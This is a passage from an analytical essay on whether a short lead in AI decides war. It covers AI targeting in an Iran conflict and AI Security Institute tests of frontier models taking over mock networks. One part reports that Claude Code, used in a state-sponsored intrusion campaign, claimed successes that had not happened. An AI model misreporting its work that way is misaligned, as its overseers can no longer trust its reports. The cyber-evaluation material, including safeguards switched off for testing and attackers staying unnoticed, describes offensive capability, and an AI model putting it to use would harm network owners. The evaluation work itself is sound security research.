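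AI's role is much less certain. In Klare's account of the preliminary assessment, the school was added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But he also quotes officials who told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to "human error in wartime", and he considers AI's role unclear. O'Connor mentions reports of ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The defence analyst John Arquilla goes further in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an essay in the magazine Noema, and treats the AI's use of old data as part of the cause.

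Outdated maps can cause such a mistake without AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA blamed old maps for that too. If the school was on Central Command's old list, the error may have occurred before Maven processed the site. Maven could still have made things worse, for example by giving the site a high priority or by presenting old information so neatly that nobody thought to check it.

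Striking more targets a day produces more errors even if the software is as careful as the people it replaces. If one target in 1,000 is really a school or clinic and reviewers catch half of these mistakes, an air force that strikes 150 targets a day would hit a school or clinic about every two weeks. At 1,000 targets a day, it would hit one every two days. Shorter reviews would make these mistaken strikes more frequent.

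Arquilla calculates that at 500 targets a day, each gets just under three minutes of consideration. That would be true if one officer reviewed every target in turn, but ten officers working in parallel could spend nearly half an hour on each. The number of officers who did this work isn't public.

Software could also prevent some of these errors, for instance by comparing every target with recent satellite images. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features, so they don't get them. The Pentagon's investigation could clarify AI's role by establishing when the school went onto the list, whether Maven changed its priority and what the reviewing officer saw.

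### Winning engagements without winning the war

The United States has won almost all the engagements. Its aircraft can attack nearly anywhere in Iran at little risk. Caine said on 8 April that they had destroyed about 80 per cent of Iran's air defences. By 6 April, Central Command had counted more than 155 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed.

At the campaign level, the result is mixed: American aircraft can fly freely over Iran, but merchant ships can't safely use the strait. Iranian launches fell sharply after the first four days but never stopped for long. Caine also said that American and allied forces had destroyed Iran's ability to project power beyond its borders, but Iran's attacks on five other countries in the summer show that he exaggerated.

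The political result is harder to judge because the aims kept changing. Trump at first urged Iranians to take over their government. The White House later settled on four objectives: destroying Iran's missiles, destroying its navy, ending its support for armed groups abroad and ensuring that it never got a nuclear weapon. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours military restraint, lists regime collapse instead of destroying the navy, and concludes that the United States has achieved none of the four aims on its list. The United States has come closest to success against the navy. The regime survived, it still has missiles, and inspectors can't verify where its enriched uranium is. Reopening the strait, which was open when the war began, has also become an aim.

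The administration measures success differently. Cooper says his forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days by degrading Iran's ability to threaten the region. Trump argues that the blockade is choking Iran's economy and that he therefore needs neither a deal nor a return to major strikes. The Washington Institute's *Iran Didn't Win the War*, published in June, supports a modest version of this case, in which final victory is unattainable and the task is to keep Iran weaker than it was in 2023.

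Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, disagrees. In *The Iran War* (Schmitt, 2026), published by Just Security on 20 November, he argues that the United States has won nearly every engagement but is losing the war. Even if Iran is weaker than before, the United States can still be losing, because it now has to fight or bargain for passage through a strait that its ships used freely in February. Schmitt has the better case so far if the war is judged by the White House's own aims. But he calls defeat only likely, and the blockade could still force Iran to make concessions.

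His explanation, set out in August in Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, is partly that the benefit of speed soon faded. The opening strikes came faster than Iran could respond, but the United States had no follow-up operation ready to exploit the confusion. Killing Khamenei on the first day used up the greatest threat before any bargaining began. It also convinced Iran's leaders that they were fighting for survival, so they were willing to endure a great deal. They had also prepared for such an attack. According to War on the Rocks, the Revolutionary Guards formally adopted a decentralised command structure in 2005, designed to survive the loss of senior leaders.

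Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said targeting software is built to produce as many good targets as possible and doesn't assess whether hitting them will achieve anything. The former officials in O'Connor's article say the systems largely did what they were programmed to do, although the headline refers to AI's betrayal.

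Arquilla thinks bombing an enemy's homeland seldom wins a war by itself, and that AI hasn't changed this. The United States flattened North Korean cities but only got a draw, and it lost in Vietnam despite dropping more bombs on the North than it had on Nazi Germany. He grants that 78 days of bombing helped persuade Serbia to leave Kosovo in 1999. His argument is limited to bombing an enemy's homeland. He admires Ukraine's AI-guided drones and expects AI to be much more useful in close support of troops and ships. The Iran war is therefore weak evidence of what AI could do in a ground battle.

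### Ferguson's objection

Ferguson, by contrast, argued in June that the United States lost "a war it should have won" because it lacked large forces of cheap, AI-enabled drones and good defences against Iran's. He thinks tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day could have covered Iran's coast, weapons depots and launch sites and destroyed many more speedboats and mobile launchers. Walls of thousands of defensive drones could also have protected ships and oil facilities, and "possibly" kept the strait open. On this view, the war confirms that falling behind in adoption is dangerous.

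The shortage Ferguson describes was real. CENTCOM listed LUCAS attack drones and counter-drone systems among the equipment in use in March, but the United States had far fewer than he has in mind. Gulf states were reportedly running low on interceptors after three weeks. The escorts also partly support his argument, because thousands of ships have passed through the strait under American protection without a deal with Iran.

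Other evidence is less favourable to him. CSIS notes that some Gulf states reported stopping 80 to 90 per cent of Iranian drones and missiles, which is about equal to Ukraine's best rate. Better drone defences would have been cheaper to sustain but might not have stopped many more weapons. Ukraine also uses most of its drones against troops along a known front line, while American drones, launched from ships and bases that Iran could attack, would have had to search a long, mountainous coast.

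Just Security raises a more basic difficulty, which is that Iran can keep most ships away with a credible threat, without hitting many of them. Suppose that 50 ships a day use the strait and Iran fires 20 weapons at them, each aimed at a different ship. If defences stop 85 per cent of the weapons, each ship has a 6 per cent chance of being hit. If they stop 95 per cent, the chance is still 2 per cent, which few shipowners would accept. The chance falls to 0.2 per cent only if American forces also destroy enough launchers to cut Iran's attacks from 20 a day to two. Ferguson's plan would need both the 95 per cent interception rate and the cut in attacks, and months of air supremacy with Maven have not eliminated the launchers.

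The United States had much better AI models than Iran throughout the war, so even if Ferguson is right, it did not suffer from a small lag in AI. In his account, it lacked a whole class of weapons and the factories to make them. That supports the view that adoption matters more than a few months' lead in models.

The main alternative explanation is that unclear war aims, the geography of the strait and Iran's resolve decided the outcome. Al Majalla's *The US is learning the wrong lessons in Iran* accepts that lists of missing minesweepers, interceptors and drone defences are useful but doubts they are the main lesson. The shortage of drones could explain only why American forces failed to keep the strait open once the war had started, because the United States had the same shortage in February, when the strait was open.

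Daily shipping and insurance records could help separate the two explanations. If traffic recovers as the United States adds escorts and interceptors, while Iran's demands stay the same, Ferguson's case is stronger. If traffic mostly rises after agreements and falls after Iranian threats, resolve and diplomacy probably matter more. Records of what hit each ship would also help, because a wall of drones in the air wouldn't stop a mine. These records are still poor, and CBS News reports that it is sometimes unclear whether a missile or a mine struck a ship.

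A better test may come if the Pentagon receives the 300,000 small drones it plans to buy by 2027 and sends many of them to the Gulf. If Iran's attacks on shipping continued at the same rate, Ferguson's explanation would be hard to defend. If the attacks nearly stopped but Iran still refused American terms, his explanation would hold for the strait, but his critics would be right about the war as a whole.

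## Cyber conflict: test results and records of real operations

In the Gulf, the supply of aircraft and bombs limited what better targeting software could achieve. Cyber operations have fewer physical limits. A model that finds software flaws needs chips and electricity, but no missile factory or trained brigade, and a method for breaking into one network may work on a thousand others the same day. If a lag of a few months can decide any kind of conflict, it is most likely to be one over control of networks.

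### Why a small edge could count for more

An attacker may need only one flaw in a program, so the defender has to find and fix them all. Every copy of the program has the same flaws, and attackers can easily copy a method that works. But if the defender finds a flaw first, fixing it stops every attacker from using it.

Take a program with 100 flaws. The attacker's tool finds 95 per cent of them and the defender's finds 90 per cent, independently of each other. If the defender repairs everything it finds before the attack, the average number of flaws left for the attacker is

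$$100 \times 0.95 \times (1 - 0.90) = 9.5$$

If the defender's tool also finds 95 per cent of the flaws, only 4.75 usable flaws remain. The improvement of five percentage points halves the number of usable flaws because it halves the share that the defender misses. The attacker gains much less from the same improvement. Raising its tool from 90 to 95 per cent against the weaker defender would increase the usable flaws only from 9.0 to 9.5.

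But halving the number of flaws hardly helps if the attacker needs only one. With an average of 4.75 flaws left, the attacker still has about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. The defender would have to find about 99.3 per cent of all flaws to cut that chance to 50 per cent. Most real intrusions require several weaknesses in a row, which improves the defender's chances.

Tools that use similar models probably find many of the same flaws. If both sides used exactly the same tool and the defender used it first, the attacker would find no flaws left to exploit. A defender can therefore gain a lot from early access to the model that attackers will have later.

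Slow patching can undo these gains, because a repair protects a machine only once it is installed. If the defender with the 95 per cent tool has installed only 80 per cent of its repairs when the attack comes, it has closed 76 flaws, and the attacker can use about 23 of the other 24. A defender with the 90 per cent tool who has installed 95 per cent of the repairs leaves the attacker about 14 usable flaws.

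A rival's lag also matters more the faster defenders patch their machines. If a rival's models find the same flaws seven months later, and half of the remaining vulnerable machines are patched every month, fewer than 1 per cent are still vulnerable by then. If each halving takes six months, as it might on warships or in power stations that can't easily shut down, 45 per cent are still vulnerable. After a test in December, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

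### Tests on mock networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds mock networks and measures how far AI models get towards taking them over without human help. The first network that any model fully took over, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached a similar level. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

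| Reported in 2026 | Model | Mock network | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones, weakly defended | 3 of 10 |
| by June | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| by June | newer Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| by June | newer Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy, hardened | none |
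| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy was much harder than the earlier networks. It had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI took five months to build it, and AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The newest model typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to solve it.

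This is the best evidence so far that a few months can matter. OpenAI released the three models within about half a year, and the oldest failed every time while the newer two succeeded in every completed run. But a pass-or-fail test exaggerates a gap when its difficulty falls between the abilities of two models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, used challenges graded by difficulty on real software and hardware. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 39 per cent of the hard ones, a little more than twice the 17 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol solved. Neither solved any in the top category.

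In July AISI found that two Chinese models with published weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI warned that this finding could not be used to predict whether such models would match the more recent jumps in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

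AI cyber capability has been improving so quickly that even a short lag can leave a model well behind. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four to seven months ahead can reliably complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long.

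None of AISI's networks had human defenders. Zero Energy ran automatic protection software, but nobody watched for intruders or responded to them (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. Zero Energy was small and had no real users, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

Two models with the same perfect score on a network without human defenders could perform very differently against a security team, because a slower attacker gives the team more time to notice it. If the team had a 5 per cent chance of noticing an intruder in any given hour, GPT-6.2 Astra would finish a run of typical length unnoticed about 45 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra, which typically needed 42.6 hours, would do so only 11 per cent of the time. The 5 per cent figure is invented, and a model that tried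 to stay hidden would probably work more slowly.

Some real networks are not much better guarded than AISI's test networks. CISA, the US cyber agency, sent its own test attackers into two critical infrastructure organisations. They gained extensive control of both, and only one security team detected and contained the initial intrusion (The Hacker News, *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*, 2026). In summer 2026, AI models from four American companies reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). The lack of defenders is therefore a serious weakness in tests meant to represent a military headquarters, but a smaller one if the target is a badly run water company.

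### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. It also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models.

How much they gained from the model itself is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from exploiting it, which means working out how an attacker could use it. It combined about 15 tests, most of them of exploitation, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months.

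The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Twenty-one large organisations recorded serious flaws at 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers. But Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had paid for the search. In curl, a widely used program that its developers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model probably helped defenders more by judging which flaws were real and serious than by finding them, which saves people a lot of checking.

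Access went mainly to large companies. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes Glasswing as a programme limited to a few major technology firms. Epoch AI cites reports from partners including Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business, all American. AISI gave the British government a way to test the model, but testing its abilities is different from using it to repair a ministry's systems.

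Most European governments therefore benefited indirectly, by installing the patches that these companies released. Those patches cover browsers and cloud services but not software that only one government runs, such as a national tax system or a frigate's fire control. A government needed its own access to the tool to check such code before rivals had a similar one, and the US export controls of June 2026 showed that Washington could withhold that access.

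Companies repaired software much faster in the following months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month that autumn. By early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation. Glasswing may have helped prevent one, but so may other companies' models and programmes, and nobody can count the attacks that would otherwise have happened.

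Later that month the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and many attackers relied on cheap open models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An attacker can use a model well behind the frontier to breach an organisation that has not fixed its old weaknesses, so for many victims it would have made little difference whether the attacker's software was seven months old.

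### The cryptography findings

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that keeps internet communications secret and proves who sent them. They had told the US government first. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

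*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods and have not named the weak algorithms. US agencies described the danger differently in two notices on 2 December. In one, three agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the National Security Agency (NSA) alone called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

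For at least a few months, two leading US AI companies and US officials have known of weaknesses in internet security that affect everyone's communications, while most other governments have not. The companies consulted Washington on what to disclose and when. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime". However, The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026) reports that both companies kept testing after a request to stop expanding their encryption research.

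The United States briefed Britain, but a government without such a briefing knows only that some widely used cryptography is weak, so it can't tell which of its systems to replace first. RAND's exercise about a sudden Chinese lead in cyber operations puts American officials in a similar position.

The lead may be short. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, which suggests that a third could do so, and they point out in their statement that other countries also have research laboratories. If a government needs three years to replace the affected systems and a rival makes the same discovery seven months after the Americans, the rival has 29 months to attack the systems not yet replaced. It can also use the discovery on messages it intercepted and stored years ago, which no later upgrade can protect.

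Computing power could preserve the lead for longer. The companies told the NSA that they could plausibly break encryption if they had more computing power, according to an Axios report summarised by Constantin (2026) in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*. If so, a rival with fewer chips might discover a weakness but be unable to exploit it.

Nobody has publicly shown that a state has used these weaknesses, and reading an enemy's messages doesn't win a war by itself. Britain read much of Germany's coded radio traffic during the Second World War, which helped the Allies a great deal, but they still had to fight until 1945. The findings are strong evidence that a small lead in AI can produce a large advantage in knowledge, at least for a time, but they don't show what a government could do with that advantage.

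### What cyberattacks have done in wars

Russia and Ukraine have attacked each other's networks since 2014, so their conflict offers the longest record of cyber operations alongside heavy fighting. In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov compared the timing of 1,841 cyberattacks with that of more than 26,000 military operations between 2014 and 2016, to see whether either tended to follow the other. The cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting, and hackers on both sides struggled to respond to events on the battlefield. Data from Syria gave a similar result.

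Most of these attacks were fairly simple, such as overloading a website, and public data leave out secret intelligence work. Commanders who read the enemy's plans might move their guns before an attack, and the data would not show the hacking that made this possible. The study is good evidence that the kind of hacking common at the time did not change the fighting, but it can't rule out that better hacking would.

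Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) argues that even skilled operations disappoint because speed, intensity and control work against one another. An attacker has to operate secretly inside somebody else's system, and learning how that system works takes time. Hurrying is likely to make the effect weaker or harder to control. Aiming for a bigger effect raises the risk that the defender will notice or that the attack will spread further than intended.

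His main cases are Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, after well over a year of preparation, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers for up to six hours. A second attack a year later blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The NotPetya attack of 2017 was far more intense, but the attackers lost control of it. It spread around the world, including to Russian companies, and did about $10 billion of damage.

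Cyberattacks during the full-scale war have been larger but have followed a similar pattern. Just before the invasion in February 2022, Russia disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and other European countries. A Ukrainian official first called this a huge loss of communications, but later said that the army had relied mainly on landlines. In December 2023, hackers who had been inside Ukraine's largest mobile network since at least May shut it down, leaving some 24 million customers without service, many for days. Ukraine's security service said this had no great effect on the army, which used other systems. Both attacks clearly succeeded, but there is no sign that either changed which side held any town.

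### How states use AI in intrusions

In the best-documented case, Anthropic detected a campaign in September 2025 that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and got into a few. According to IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, the AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, while people chose the targets, reviewed what it found and approved further steps. Some of the successes in Claude's reports had not happened, so the people had to check its work.

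If people do only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same number of experts can run five to ten times as many operations. China's lag in AI did not hold these hackers back, because they could use an American model until the company noticed. A national lead in cyber models matters only if the leading country's companies stop its rivals' hackers from using their models.

AI also gives weaker attackers abilities they lacked. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre et al., 2026) concludes that the AI agents of April 2026 make offensive operations possible for people without special expertise. In an earlier RAND trial, models from 2025 had given participants no statistically significant help. This change matters more to a criminal gang or a small state than to China or the United States, which already employ many skilled hackers.

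### Whether AI removes the old limits

*Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026), written for RAND by a former Pentagon official, gives three reasons why states have almost always used cyber weapons for tactical purposes. Attackers could not confidently predict the effects of their operations, complicated secrecy rules got in the way, and they never had enough experts to carry out sophisticated attacks at scale. Sulmeyer considers the shortage of experts the most important limit, and he expects AI agents to expand the strategic potential of cyber operations mainly by relieving it.

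The Chinese campaign and the Zero Energy results support him on that point. AI may help less with the other two. An attacker can't learn from access to a power company's network how quickly engineers will restore the supply, or whether a blackout will frighten a government or make it more determined. An officer can't plan a ground attack around a cyber weapon if secrecy rules forbid anyone to tell him about it.

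More experts could still turn isolated, opportunistic attacks into sustained campaigns with strategic effects. Just Security describes a threshold between the two and says AI agents are now approaching it. Its example of a sustained campaign is the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, discovered in 2015. Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks and stole the security clearance files of millions of people, which was a major intelligence success but gained China no territory.

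AI could also weaken Maschmeyer's trade-off between speed and control, because an attacker who can study a network in 15 hours instead of several months gives up less control by moving quickly. The trade-off between intensity and control would remain, because an operation against more networks gives defenders more chances to notice it.

AISI's tests measure the limit that Sulmeyer expects AI to ease most. They are good evidence that a state could soon attack many ordinary networks at once with few experts, especially networks that nobody watches closely. But they are poor evidence about war, because the models' goal on Zero Energy was only to gain administrative control of part of the network. The models did not have to keep that access for months, or shut down a railway on the morning of an invasion and keep it shut while engineers worked to reopen it.

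Testing the claim about small lags would require an opponent. One side could attack a network with a new model while the other defended it with a model seven months older, and then the two could swap models. AISI said in April that it planned to build networks with active monitoring and real-time response, which would make this comparison possible. If the side with the newer model won only when defenders were slow to patch, governments would do better to spend money on patching than on a lead in models.

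### Defence in the long run

Attackers seem to have the advantage for now. Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker can let an agent try something and see whether it works, while a hospital needs someone to approve a change before software makes it to a machine that patients depend on. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a 2025 report by CSET, finds no single answer to which side AI will favour, because both attackers and defenders vary so much.

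Burdette and his colleagues at RAND think defence could gain in the long run. They advise the US military to use AI for cyber resilience, which includes the ability to keep working during an attack. Defence could plausibly gain because developers can use the best tools to find and fix flaws in a program before they release it, so customers never have to install patches for those flaws.

AI could greatly reduce the number of flaws left in software. If programmers add 20 flaws a year to a system and find and remove half the total each year, the number left after each round of repairs settles at 20. If AI lets them find and remove 90 per cent, it settles at about two. But AI also writes code, and if it led programmers to add 200 flaws a year, the number would rise to about 22. Systems that engineers rarely update would gain least, and armed forces keep many of those in service for decades.
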